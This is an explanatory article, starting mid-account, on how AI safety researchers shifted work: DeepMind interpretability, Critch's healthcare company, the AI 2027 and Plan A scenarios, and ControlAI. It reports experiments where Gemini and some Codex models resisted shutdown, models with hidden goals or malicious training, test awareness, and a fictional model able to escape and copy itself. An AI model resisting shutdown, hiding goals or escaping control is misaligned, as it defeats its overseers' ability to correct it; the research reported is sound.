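Senthooran Rajamanoharan read the model's reasoning and found that it was confused about its instructions. Sometimes it thought it had to finish the problems, which it couldn't do if the computer shut down. At other times it guessed that the script was a puzzle its operator wanted it to solve. When he changed the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, the model stopped resisting. In a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Nanda said the model complied even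 when told that its operators would delete it and replace it with a better one.

A model's written reasoning does not always show why it acts. Nanda had helped with a study in which models contradicted themselves when researchers swapped the order of two chemical elements in a question, but never mentioned the order in their reasoning. The effect of changing the prompt is therefore better evidence of why Gemini acted as it did than the reasoning that suggested the change. That evidence applies only to Gemini, and the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

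### How much the forecasts mattered

Progress in AI gave the team better models to study. Researchers had theorized for years that models might behave differently when they recognized a test, but before 2025 they had seen little more than passing remarks from models about being tested. They can now study this behaviour, along with deception and cheating in training, in models that companies use. Like the new experiments Lawrence Chan described, these topics would attract researchers even if nobody's forecast had changed.

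The team was also disappointed with what it and others had achieved. Models represent some concepts across several layers. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts can compensate, which hides what the disabled part did. Reasoning models add thousands of words of intermediate text and may use outside software, so an explanation of how a model produces one word covers only a small part of what it does. Larger autoencoders captured concepts that smaller ones had left out as error, but the error showed no sign of disappearing.

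Google DeepMind wrote that the time until AGI is "plausibly relatively short", and it considered two to five years likely enough to particularly value work that would produce results within that time. It also wanted results within about ten years whatever the forecast, arguing that even if AGI were 20 years away, researchers would learn faster by working in short steps with regular feedback.

The results with probes and the advice to try simple methods first would hold under any forecast. The team's advice about what other researchers should work on depends more on time. The team thinks an additional interpretability researcher will usually do more good on tasks related to safety than on reverse-engineering, but it concedes that reverse-engineering might succeed with enough time and investment. Twenty years would provide much more of both, but it would also give companies more time to replace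 today's kind of model, which would make research tied to current models less valuable.

Time seemed to matter more in the July interview. According to Wiblin's introduction, Nanda thought the most ambitious version of interpretability was probably dead, because researchers could not overcome the barriers before competition pushed companies to deploy human-level AI. MIRI had similarly given up on agent foundations because of both the difficulty of the work and the time left to do it. But Nanda's team had already turned away from autoencoders after its experiments. He still expected interpretability to be useful, though he had come to expect a high chance of a moderate benefit instead of a low chance of an enormous one.

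Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought time was short, as Nanda did, but he wanted to pursue full understanding of AI systems faster. He compared this goal to an extremely precise MRI scan that would fully reveal how an AI system works. In an essay, he wrote that recent breakthroughs had convinced him the field had a real chance of success, and that interpretability had to "move fast" to be ready in time because AI was advancing so quickly. He and Nanda disagreed about whether full understanding was achievable in the time available, and that disagreement explains their choices better than when they expected AGI.

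The team also responded to the suspicion that it had changed course to prove its worth to Google, saying that it had a great deal of freedom and that people outside the AI companies had recommended a similar approach. Employees would be unlikely to say otherwise in public, but the failed experiments were reason enough to drop autoencoders, even without pressure from Google.

### Objections and replies

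Some critics feared that the team would sacrifice breakthroughs for quick results. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, wrote that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them, and that planning for impact within ten years would discourage such work. He also accused much of the field of no longer trying to solve alignment.

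The team accepted that curiosity-driven research may produce the most important discoveries, and its members disagreed about how much of it to do. But the team thought that interpretability already had plenty, because researchers enjoy it, and that most people persist too long with ideas that aren't working. It described the two-week limit as a point to check progress and decide whether to continue or try another approach to the same problem.

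The limit helps only if good ideas show early promise. Suppose one idea in twenty is good. A researcher who spends two weeks on each can try 26 in a year and has about a 74 percent chance of trying at least one good one. Someone who spends six months on each can try only two, with about a 10 percent chance. But if a good idea looks no better than a bad one after two weeks, the first researcher will abandon the good ideas too. The team allows more time for research whose results take longer to appear, such as designing new kinds of network.

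Others asked what would happen if AGI turned out to be very different from today's language models. The team replied that this would count against almost all experimental safety research, and that if AGI comes soon, the first dangerous systems will probably resemble current ones. This reply is weaker if AGI is far away, and it may be weaker than it looks even if AGI is near, since the team expects in the companion post that models will eventually reason in lists of numbers instead of words. The team could not have read such a model's thoughts the way it read Gemini's. The team considers this problem important but doesn't know which of today's experimental models would be a good stand-in for those future ones.

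Researchers may also get better at the proxy task without getting closer to the goal. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the change, calls this the main risk of the approach. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model has openly written that it should lie. Such a detector could get an excellent score and still miss a model that lied strategically. The team's remedy is to keep looking for ways that scores on the task could improve without progress toward the goal, and to change the task when this happens.

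This had already been a problem in an experiment that the team admires. Anthropic researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked colleagues who didn't know the goal to discover it. The colleagues had access to the training data, which included a small share of obviously suspicious documents, so some of the successful methods amounted to an elaborate search for those documents. The training data of a real model with a hidden goal might contain no such documents. The team still thought the experiment had taught researchers something about finding hidden goals, but doubted that those methods would work outside the test.

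In May 2026 the blogger Yogesh argued in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that judging research by such results gradually crowds out understanding. In his view, interpretability researchers must do the extra work of studying a model's internals while competing with easier methods that ignore them. Projects then survive if they improve a score, whether or not anyone learns how the model works. His example was Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into ordinary text. Their developers warned that nobody can trace a statement in the text to a particular part of the activation, and that the text may describe thoughts the model never had. Yogesh concluded that the method did not explain the model and might also be unsafe to rely on.

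The team had tried to avoid this problem by allowing proxy tasks that test understanding. For example, if a model's refusals depend on a single direction in its activations, removing that direction should make it answer requests it would normally refuse, and the team had found that it did. Such a correct prediction counts as success even if it doesn't improve a safety score. Yogesh's example is also weak evidence about the DeepMind team, since Anthropic developed the method and he didn't show that pressure to beat simpler methods had caused its faults. His worry is more serious for funding and hiring, because managers can compare scores much more easily than explanations.

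A longtime critic of interpretability said the disappointment had been entirely foreseeable. The critic had left the field out of a 2021 list of unsolved problems in AI safety because of doubts about it, and blamed its long dominance on the community's excessive admiration for a few people. The critic also thanked Nanda for explaining the change in public, since most people change direction quietly. The critic's early doubts support the view that the team could have made its decision without short timelines. But the critic's correct prediction does not show that the attempt was unreasonable, because the team needed its experiments to learn which parts of the work were useful.

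### Later results

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, gave further evidence against judging autoencoders by how well they rebuild activations. It tested them on artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of those features, even though they accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data. The proportion could differ in a real language model, but the result confirms that an autoencoder can rebuild its data fairly well without finding the right concepts. Google DeepMind kept the technique as a tool. Three weeks after the team announced its change of direction, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, the successor to its earlier set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma models.

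The best evidence that more basic research can still succeed came from Anthropic in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). People can describe and deliberately use only a small part of what their brains are doing. Drawing on this idea from neuroscience, the researchers investigated whether language models have a similar division. They looked for activations that a model was ready to put into words, even if it never did.

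Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a tiny change in an activation at one layer would affect the model's final layer, at the same word and at later ones. The researchers averaged this effect over many positions in 1,000 texts:

*J*ₗ = E[∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*)], for *t*′ ≥ *t*

Here *h*(*l*, *t*) is the activation at layer *l* and position *t*, and E means the average. Multiplying an activation by *J*ₗ and then applying the model's usual step for choosing its next word gives a ranked list of words the activation tends to make the model produce. Averaging over many texts separates this general tendency from the activation's effect in a particular sentence. In one test, the researchers told Claude to count to five and introspect deeply. As Claude counted, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", though neither word was in the prompt or the answer.

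Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the research, including two neuroscientists who had helped develop the theory of consciousness that inspired it. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the researchers replaced the model's internal representation of Spanish with French while it read a Spanish passage. When questioned, the model identified the passage's language as French and the country's currency before the euro as the franc, but it could still continue the passage in Spanish. The representation affected what the model could report and reason about, but not its routine ability to write the language.

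The research also proved useful for safety. In some tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" when the model had not mentioned that it might be in a test, and removing the representations of those words could bring out hidden harmful behaviour. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". The researchers also trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even without interruptions, and removing the representations formed by this training largely undid the improvement.

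This is some evidence for Ngo's view, because the researchers started with a broad scientific question and ended with methods for auditing and training models. It offers much less support for full reverse-engineering. The representations accounted for less than 10 percent of the variation in activations at any layer, and the lens can directly identify only concepts that the model can express as a single unit of text, usually a word or part of one. *J-Space* (2026), an article by a member of Hugging Face's online community, also noted that researchers had announced several earlier ways of reading a model's thoughts. Gurnee and colleagues did meet one of the DeepMind team's main demands, since they tested their explanation by changing the representations and observing what the model did.

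Nanda wrote one of the invited commentaries and independently replicated some of the findings on a model whose weights are public, so at least part of the result can be reproduced without access to Anthropic's own models. Other researchers can now check whether the lens detects or suppresses a model's awareness that it is being tested better than a steering direction made from two prompts does. Sparse autoencoders failed that comparison.

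## Andrew Critch leaves research for a healthcare company

Nanda's team changed its methods but kept doing alignment research. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who began working on how to control advanced AI in 2012, now runs a company that uses AI to help patients. He expects AGI within a few years, but he thinks the greater danger will come afterwards, as the economy gradually stops needing people. He thinks alignment research will do little to prevent this.

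### From game theory to a video game

Critch was a research fellow at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. He then worked full time at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, until 2021. One of his main subjects was open-source game theory, which studies how programs behave when they can read each other's code.

Suppose two companies would both gain by cooperating, but each would gain more by cheating a partner who cooperates. Each company hands the decision to a copy of the same program, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other copy will. Löb's theorem guarantees that both copies find the proof and cooperate, even though each copy's decision depends on the other's. This is the same theorem that stopped the toy program in tiling research from relying on its own copy. Critch worked on the more realistic case in which the programs have limited computing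 time.

Around the time he was at MIRI, Critch concluded that researchers would neglect "multipolar" risks, those that arise when many AI systems and organizations act at once. He thought these were harder to turn into definite research problems than the risk of a single system taking over. He first tried to address them through game theory, and only in 2021 decided that he should build a profitable business instead.

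In spring 2022 Critch began running the business, Encultured AI, full time and cut his research at Berkeley to about a day a week. ChatGPT came out more than six months later, so it can't explain why he left full-time research.

He was still working on alignment at that point. Encultured planned to build a platform for AI safety and alignment experiments, connected to products for the public, starting with a video game. If an experimental AI system joined the game and spoiled it for the human players, its developers would have a reason not to let it act on its own in the real world. Readers of the announcement pointed out that a capable system might recognize the game as a test and behave differently elsewhere, a weakness that evaluations also have. One reader, who had failed to finish several games, thought there was an 80 percent chance that the company would give up within a year.

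The company left gaming, probably by the start of 2024. The Org, a website of company and staff profiles, lists Critch as chief executive of Encultured from December 2021 and of HealthcareAgents, its healthcare business, from January 2024. A third-party profile is weak evidence for an exact month, but by about mid-2024 a reader of the old announcement was asking what had happened to the game. In a thread mocking the company, the anonymous forum user Sailor Sega Saturn quoted its blog as saying that it had considered healthcare "a likely next step for us after gaming" since its early days.

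Critch changed his work twice, once before ChatGPT's release and once about a year after it. He has not said that ChatGPT shortened his forecast, or that a shorter forecast led him to make either change.

### The forecast of October 2024

Critch explained his reasons on 12 October 2024 in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. Without defining AGI, he gave a 20 percent chance that someone would develop it the following year and an 80 percent chance that someone would do so before the end of 2029. He based the forecast on his own study of AI and on private forecasting practice he began in 2010, and he did not expect debate to change his mind.

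At the end of 2025, forecasters did not generally accept any system as AGI. In 2026 they were still trying to predict when it would arrive, and *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* lists remaining gaps, such as models' difficulty with complex real-world tasks.

The absence of AGI in 2025 is only slight evidence against Critch, who had given it a 20 percent chance of arriving by the end of that year. A reader who had given equal weight to Critch and a forecaster who said 2 percent would now give them weights of about 45 and 55 percent. If nothing else had changed his view, Critch's probability of AGI by the end of 2029 would fall only from 80 percent to (80 − 20) / (100 − 20), or 75 percent.

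### How an economy could stop serving people

Critch calls the danger he most wants to prevent "industrial dehumanization". He divides the economy by whom each industry serves. Mining, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight can help build and maintain machines, so he groups them as the machine economy. Healthcare, agriculture, education and entertainment serve people and are of no use to machines. He groups these with care of the environment as the human economy.

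Once AI can do every job, businesses may no longer need people as workers or customers. An automated mine could sell metal to an automated factory, which makes robots for the mine and for the power station that supplies them both. If these businesses outbid farms and hospitals for land, water and energy, people could lose what they need to live, even if no machine attacks them. Critch thinks humanity could die out this way, through pollution, resource depletion, war or some combination of these.

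The AI systems could remain obedient throughout. Critch expects 1 to 10 percent of people to tolerate the process, and to gain power from it until they too die. He calls their attitude "successionism", meaning acceptance that machines will replace humanity within our lifetimes. Some of these people may care more about their own goals than about everyone else's survival. Others may think humanity deserves to end, or regard AI systems as its children. After talking with hundreds of colleagues, Critch estimates that more than 1 percent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 percent, would accept human extinction for the sake of some other goal. This estimate is little more than an impression, because the people he knows are not a random sample.

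Critch left alignment research because a method that makes AI do what its owner wants gives no protection against an owner who doesn't mind if humanity disappears. He is glad that others work on making AI obedient, because it reduces the chance that people will lose control of the first AGI systems. But he doesn't think this work shows how to run an economy in which obedient machines can do all the work.

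### The probabilities

Critch estimated that humanity had about a 15 percent chance of surviving the development of AI. He divided the remaining 85 percent between two ways humanity could die out.

| Outcome | Probability | When |
|---|---|---|
| People lose control of one of the first AGI systems, and humanity dies out | 35% | 28 points before 2030, with everyone dead before 2040 |
| People keep control at first but gradually give it up to AI, and humanity dies out | 50% | 40 points between 2030 and 2040, with the last deaths between 2040 and 2050 |
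| Humanity survives | 15% | |

The three figures add up to 100 percent, and the 28 and 40 points are each 80 percent of the risk they belong to. An earlier wording of the post, which Critch quoted in a reply to a reader, gave 44 points instead of 40, presumably by mistake, since 44 is 80 percent of 55 rather than 50. In the same exchange he spoke of an 85 percent chance that everyone would be dead by 2050, but the post gives dates for only 68 of those 85 points.

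Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50 percent chance of gradual extinction is also a stronger claim than it looks, because it already accounts for the possibility that people lose control of the first AGI systems. He gives a 65 percent chance that those systems will stay under control. His figures therefore imply that if they do, the chance of humanity dying out later is 50 / 65, or about 77 percent. He gave reasons for thinking the danger serious, but no calculation that leads to a number so high.

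### Why a healthcare company

Critch's remedy is to keep the human economy rich and influential. Companies that make money by caring for people have a commercial reason to support laws that keep people alive, much as farmers have a reason to support farm subsidies. Critch wants humanity to achieve "regulatory capture", in which an interest group has so much influence over regulators that they serve it. He thinks human-serving industries must gain enough from AI in the next five years or so to keep pace with the machine economy, and that countries must eventually agree to protect those industries permanently.

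He also favours laws that require industry to keep humans involved, and social movements that celebrate humanity. But he addressed the post to the effective altruism movement, which he thought already gave plenty of attention to government and technical work and neglected business. He pointed out that releasing GPT-4 to the public had influenced AI policy far more than all the earlier reports and arguments about AGI.

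Of the human-serving industries, he preferred healthcare for several reasons:

- It adds years of healthy life whatever happens later.
- An AI system that cares for patients has to respect their autonomy and informed consent, so developers must face some of the problems of alignment in a real product.
- If the United States or China greatly improved its healthcare, the other would have little cause for alarm. Better AI for education or entertainment could look like propaganda.
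- Critch hopes that "health" has a technical meaning that applies to cells, people, companies and whole civilizations, and that AI will help researchers to define it.

He also expected to find the work rewarding even if humanity dies out soon.

The company's service is much more modest than this argument. Patients can hire the company to collect their medical records in one place, research a health question and prepare questions for a doctor's appointment. The staff use AI tools that they develop as they go, and Critch said they did not train AI on sensitive patient data. According to HealthcareAgents' *Client waitlist form for patients & clinicians interested in AI-assisted healthcare*, the company also offers support for clinicians and serves mostly clients in the United States.

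A business like this can help its customers, but it is less clear how it would protect the healthcare industry, which already accounts for more than a sixth of the American economy and has lobbied governments for decades. Critch presumably hopes that the company will grow very large or that others will copy it. He has encouraged people to found similar businesses, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he advises, gives grants to for-profit companies without taking a share in them.

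The company has also moved beyond healthcare. Critch now lists theMultiplicity.ai beside HealthcareAgents as part of the business he runs. According to its entry in G2's software directory, theMultiplicity.ai is a chat service that sends a question to AI models from several companies and shows where their answers agree and disagree. This may help people make decisions, but the case for working on healthcare isn't a reason to build it.

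### Objections and replies

One commenter thought Critch had the order of events wrong. The commenter argued that AI capable of replacing every industry would also make it easy to kill everyone quickly, by design or by accident, so a faster catastrophe would come before a slow economic decline.

Critch replied that his 35 percent already covered every case that began with a loss of control, including cases where automated industries then killed everyone. The 50 percent covered only the remaining cases. He agreed that if everyone were dead by 2035, loss of control would be the most likely cause, but he was also considering extinctions that would take until 2050. His reply doesn't fully answer the commenter, who also asked why people with obedient AI and terrible weapons would survive long enough for the economy to kill them. Critch lists armed conflict among the possible causes, so some of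 the extinctions in his 50 percent may be less gradual than the name suggests.

The same commenter asked how human-serving industries could keep their influence over regulators if people had no economic, political or military power to enforce it. Critch answered that they couldn't, and that people must keep some power over the economy. He thought they still had some in healthcare because they are its final customers. He gave humanity about a 15 percent chance of succeeding.

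That reply concedes most of the objection. Patients influence healthcare because they, their insurers or their governments pay for it, and most of that money ultimately comes from wages and taxes. If AI takes the jobs, the healthcare industry could lose its income just when Critch needs it to be powerful. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper published three months after Critch's post, gives a historical parallel in England's landed aristocrats, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The paper also quotes Critch's forecast and develops a similar worry, that people will lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces them.

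Other readers of *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* described the same difficulty as competition for resources. One expected industries run by AI to consume everything, leaving nothing for healthcare. Another replied that Critch was asking whom an industry serves, rather than who runs it, so AI could run the hospitals too. The first reader agreed, but a hospital run by AI would still have to compete for electricity and materials. A third suggested laws that reserve certain tasks for people with credentials machines cannot hold, like the existing laws for doctors and auditors. Such laws would slow economic growth and would work only as long as governments were willing to enforce them.

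Another objection to Critch's argument about successionism was that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's wealth and political power. The commenter who raised it expected the main obstacle to be getting people to agree that extinction was approaching and on which policies would stop it. If so, AI that helps people reason and reach agreement might do more good than a stronger healthcare industry, and a slow decline would leave time to use it. Critch's argument depends on successionists either controlling a large part of industry or acting where the majority cannot stop them, and he did not show that they would do either.

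*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes later accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI will progress without interruption while people steadily lose influence. Critch makes much the same assumption about the 2030s. But a society that began to suffer from automation might slow it down, and his plan relies on people being able to slow it.

### What the forecast explains

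Critch based the timing of his plan on his forecast. He feared that the healthcare industry might disappear in the 2030s, which would make no sense if he expected AGI in 2060. But he chose the direction of his work because of a concern about many AI systems acting at once, which dates from his time at MIRI. Jurkovic had a similar forecast and was content to leave later problems to AGI, whereas Critch doubted that obedient AI would solve a problem caused by the people giving it orders.

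By 2024 Critch thought loss of control of AI was much nearer than when he started, but also much less neglected. For that reason, and because he believed he was good at anticipating problems five or more years ahead, he left it mostly to others. He still spent a day to a day and a half a week on it, through writing, advocacy and philanthropy. He thought the best protection would be a strict ban on fully automated AI research within otherwise flexible regulation.

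Tsvi Benson-Tilsen also left alignment theory for work outside AI, but he doubts confident forecasts that AGI will arrive soon. After several years of theoretical research at MIRI, he turned to enhancing human intelligence, which MIRI's leaders also want before anyone attempts alignment. He focuses on genetic methods that would let parents have more intelligent children. A child born in 2030 would turn 20 in 2050, and Critch thinks humanity will probably have died out by then. Benson-Tilsen's project can help with alignment only if AGI takes decades to arrive or governments delay it that long.

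## Researchers who turned to public scenarios and political campaigning

Some people with a background in AI research chose to argue publicly for a delay like the one Benson-Tilsen's project may need. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, leads the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios of the coming years. Two of the three founders of Conjecture, an alignment research company, turned to persuading politicians through the nonprofit ControlAI.

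### Kokotajlo and his colleagues

In 2021, before he joined OpenAI as a researcher, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a blog post that described a scenario for the coming years, year by year. He had meant to continue to AGI and beyond, but by his own account he "chickened out" and stopped at 2026. He left OpenAI in 2024, saying he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. His forecast was already one of the shortest in the field, which made the company's conduct more urgent, but he did not give a change in his forecast as the reason he left.

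Some of his colleagues had also done technical research, according to the team biographies in Manuel's repost of the group's first scenario on the Effective Altruism Forum. Thomas Larsen did AI safety research at MIRI and then founded the Center for AI Policy. Eli Lifland had studied robustness, which is how well an AI system copes with unusual or hostile inputs, and was a top-ranked forecaster. Romeo Dean was a Harvard student who had held a policy fellowship. The blogger Scott Alexander volunteered to rewrite the team's text in a livelier style.

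Larsen is the clearest example of someone who left alignment research, but he had moved into policy before he began writing scenarios. The biographies don't explain these moves, so they don't show how much a forecast mattered to him or Lifland.

### *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the team published *AI 2027*, a scenario about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its AI research. *AI 2027* measures the speedup with a progress multiplier, which is 1.5 if a week of research with AI's help achieves as much as a week and a half without it. OpenBrain reaches 1.5 in early 2026. By January 2027 a new model has raised the multiplier to 3, and OpenBrain's safety team finds that the model might be able to escape and copy itself. Chinese spies steal the model in February. By the end of the year AI surpasses people at every task, and the story ends either in human extinction or in a permanent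 concentration of power.

AI 2027 drew on trends, war games, expert feedback and Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI. Its authors considered their account of 2025 and 2026 much better grounded than the rest, because they could extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, AI's contribution to its own development compounds, and so does any error in estimating it. They called the pace of events in 2027 roughly their median guess and thought it could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster.

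The team writes at this length to work out events step by step instead of relying on abstractions such as doom or utopia. In one episode, a staffer gives the president options ranging from doing nothing to nationalizing OpenBrain. The president chooses some extra security requirements, which come too late to prevent the theft. An official who reads this episode has to consider what they would have done, rather than only agree in general that AI is risky.

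Each detail added to a scenario makes it less likely to happen as written, but can make it seem more believable. Ten independent steps that are each 90 percent likely have only about a 35 percent chance of all happening. A vivid scenario can also fix a date in readers' minds more firmly than its writers intended, especially when the date is in the title.

### How the forecast has held up

Kokotajlo's forecast moved later after *AI 2027* appeared. By early 2026 his median for an automated coder, an AI that could take over all the programming at a leading AI company, was late 2029. In April 2026 the team published an update that moved it earlier, to mid-2028. That July, in an interview for 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he gave the end of 2028 as his median for the full automation of AI research.

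The team also compared its scenario with actual events. It found that AI had progressed at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace in 2025, and later put the figure closer to 75 percent. The scenario runs from April 2025 to the end of 2027. At a constant 65 percent of its pace, the same events would end in mid-2029, and at a constant 75 percent they would end in late 2028. But much of the scenario's progress comes late, when AI is doing most of the research, so the actual delay could grow or shrink quickly.

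A researcher who took the original dates literally in April 2025 would have avoided any project longer than 33 months. Based on the team's grading, they could have added 11 to 18 months to that limit. The extra time makes no difference to a six-month experiment or a theory that needs twenty years, but someone who abandoned a promising three-year project because of the scenario may have done so unnecessarily.

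In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander (2026) credits the *AI 2027* team with predicting the rapid spread of coding agents in early 2026, though as a co-author of *AI 2027* he isn't an independent judge. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that METR's time horizons seemed to be growing faster than exponentially, as *AI 2027* had predicted, but that he couldn't be certain because METR's test had become too easy for the best models. He also looks at revenue, and expects AGI to arrive well before AI companies earn the roughly $40 trillion a year he thinks automating the whole economy would be worth. If OpenAI's revenue kept tripling every year, it would reach the level he associates with AGI by the early 2030s. Revenue is a rough check at best, because it also depends on prices, competition and how quickly customers change their habits.

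Max Harms objected that decades may remain, even though he works at MIRI, which is at least as alarmed as Kokotajlo. The uncertainty stated in "AI 2027" doesn't cover that possibility well. If the events of 2027 took five times as long, they would still end around the start of 2032. The scenario offers little help to readers who want to know what to do if AGI is 30 years away, although research like Demski's would have the best chance of being finished in that case.

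Kokotajlo generally answers people with long timelines by saying that predictions that deep learning will stall have a terrible record. He says that AI developers have overcome, within a couple of years, every barrier that critics named. He thinks the best remaining candidate for a barrier is that models need far more data than people do to learn the same thing, but he expects this to matter less for AI research, where developers can generate large amounts of data. The record is a good reason to distrust the next confident claim about a particular barrier, but it is weaker evidence against a barrier that nobody has identified yet.

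### *AI 2040: Plan A*

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which had taken up most of the team's time for a year. The project describes it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The agreement has to work even if each government expects the other to cheat. Alexander explains that the governments can control who gets new chips because only a few companies design or make advanced AI chips, and all of them are in the two countries or in places that depend on them. Inspectors trace most existing chips through sales records and the electricity use of large data centres. Both countries then move their chips to sites that the other can monitor. The team estimates that this would account for 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that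 a government secretly using the other 1.5 percent would need more than ten years to gain a decisive lead.

That estimate is one reason the plan doesn't call for a much longer delay. The team also expects the agreement to break down eventually, as arms control treaties often have. As chips and algorithms improve, a dangerous project will need less hardware and become easier to hide. To make cheating less attractive, the plan would let each country destroy the data centres that the other builds after the deal. The United States might build some in Mongolia, for example, and China some in Canada, so that an attack on them would be less likely to start a war.

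In the mid-2030s the two countries pause AI development once systems are about as capable as the best human experts. Developers keep these systems in heavily guarded data centres, have AIs from other companies watch them, and first try to make them honest enough to trust with research. Developers then put vast numbers of them to work on alignment. Kokotajlo doubts that ten years would be enough if only people did the research, so his plan, like Jurkovic's, depends on handing it to AIs. But he rejects the idea that the work could be finished in a few months. Quick tests and repairs would not be enough, because a misaligned system that understood its situation could hide the fault until it was too late for its developers to act.

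In the best case, the researchers would replace today's AI with a more mathematical kind whose alignment they could prove. This is close to what agent foundations researchers hoped for, except that AIs would do most of the work. Wentworth's worry about plausible but worthless research therefore applies to this plan. The researchers would address it only by making the AIs more trustworthy before relying on them.

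The team estimates a 5 to 20 percent chance that something like Plan A will happen. Kokotajlo cites about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if that happens. These figures imply a 4 to 17 percent chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids total catastrophe. He expects that nobody will solve the problems in time, but he knows of no better plan.

Alexander says Kokotajlo saw Plan A partly as a minimum standard for politicians' proposals. If someone suggests banning data centres or retraining workers, voters can ask where the policy would lead and whether it would turn out better than Plan A. Alexander also cites Milton Friedman's view that political change happens in crises and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready. On that view, the work could prove useful even if officials ignored it for years, provided the crisis came before AI was beyond control.

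### Arguments about the plan

One reader of the announcement argued that the plan restricts data centres but leaves researchers free to discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a dangerous AI on ordinary hardware. The reader wanted penalties for spreading such knowledge, similar to the laws on nuclear weapons research. A reply pointed out that the plan also includes substantial measures to slow progress in algorithms. Someone on the team's side answered that secrecy would make it harder for the public to assess AI risks and companies' safety claims, but was open to stricter rules if they gained political support and the drawbacks were manageable.

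In response to the reader's proposal, another participant objected that if American and Chinese officials both knew of an extremely efficient algorithm, either government could run it in secret, and inspections of large data centres would no longer prove much. The reader agreed that this would still be very bad and said the proposal was mainly meant to delay the algorithm's discovery.

The same reader disliked the plan's continued growth in computing power, because the researchers they trusted, including MIRI and Wentworth, needed very little of it. A plan built around that kind of research could cut the world's supply of chips, but Plan A can't do this without also cutting the number of AIs available for alignment research. A staff member at Lightcone, which had worked on the project for months, liked a variant that would restrict the supply of chips and let work on algorithms continue.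 This person thought the variant might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases, and considered Plan A the most detailed plan available, but not the best.

In another objection, a commenter argued that any extra time would be best spent making people smarter, the aim of Benson-Tilsen's work. Someone on the team's side replied that raising the intelligence of whole populations would almost certainly take more than 30 years, and that a small group of enhanced people might race to build superintelligence faster. The disagreement partly reflects how hard each side thinks alignment is. The commenter thought researchers might be further from solving it than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon.

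### Readers and influence

According to 80,000 Hours, millions of people have read *AI 2027*, including the US vice president, JD Vance. Few alignment researchers have reached so many people. But showing that the scenario influenced Vance would take evidence that he or his staff made a decision differently because of it, not just that he read it. Its effect on public opinion is also hard to separate from the effects of MIRI's book, which appeared five months later, and of the AI systems themselves.

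Kokotajlo has changed his mind about how a slowdown should begin and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, then invite China to match it. Chinese developers rely heavily on American progress, so he expects rules in the United States to slow both countries. When the team announced Plan A, it had not decided what to do next. It was considering another large scenario but noted how much time such projects take. Kokotajlo expects AI to automate its own development by the end of 2028, so a year-long project would use a significant part of the time before then.

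### From Conjecture to ControlAI

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour announced Conjecture, their alignment company in London, on 8 April 2022 (Conjecture, 2022). Most of the founders and early staff came from EleutherAI, a group that trained open language models. The company planned to study language models as simulators that can produce many different characters, develop interpretability methods that would work on models with billions of parameters, and re-examine alignment ideas that others might have dropped too soon. The founders made it a for-profit company so that it could grow quickly and give researchers enough security to develop their ideas over several years.

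The same announcement said, "We default to short timelines". The founders already expected AGI soon, almost eight months before ChatGPT's release, and at the time they saw this as a reason to do more alignment research.

Four people connect Conjecture with ControlAI. The dates for Andrea Miotti come from The Org's *Andrea Miotti*, and the date Leahy stopped leading Conjecture comes from a copy of Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*.

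| Person | At Conjecture | At ControlAI |
|---|---|---|
| Connor Leahy | Co-founder, chief executive until 2026 | US director |
| Gabriel Alfour | Co-founder | Originator of its main plan |
| Andrea Miotti | Head of strategy and governance from June 2022 | Founder and chief executive |
| Adam Shimi | Early employee, due to manage independent conceptual researchers | Policy researcher |

Miotti had been a technology policy consultant in Brussels before he joined Conjecture, so he didn't leave alignment research to campaign. Shimi, who had been an independent alignment researcher, is the clearest example of a move from research to policy. Conjecture did not turn into ControlAI, and was still publishing plans for its own software in December 2024.

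ControlAI began with short campaigns about the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the EU's AI Act and deepfakes. Alfour later wrote that the group ran these campaigns to get its funding started, and that they covered many subjects besides extinction. A critic accused the deepfake campaign of exaggerating the problem and suspected that its real aim was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading. After raising money for a longer campaign about superintelligence, the group tried conventional advocacy, but Alfour found the results unclear.

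### The Direct Institutional Plan

In December 2024 ControlAI began contacting every member of the British parliament. Alfour attributes the new approach to the poor results of the old one and doesn't mention reasoning models, although OpenAI announced o3 that month. In ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan*, campaigners first design policies to prevent superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. They then inform everyone with a role in the democratic process, including officials and journalists, and ask each of them to take a public position.

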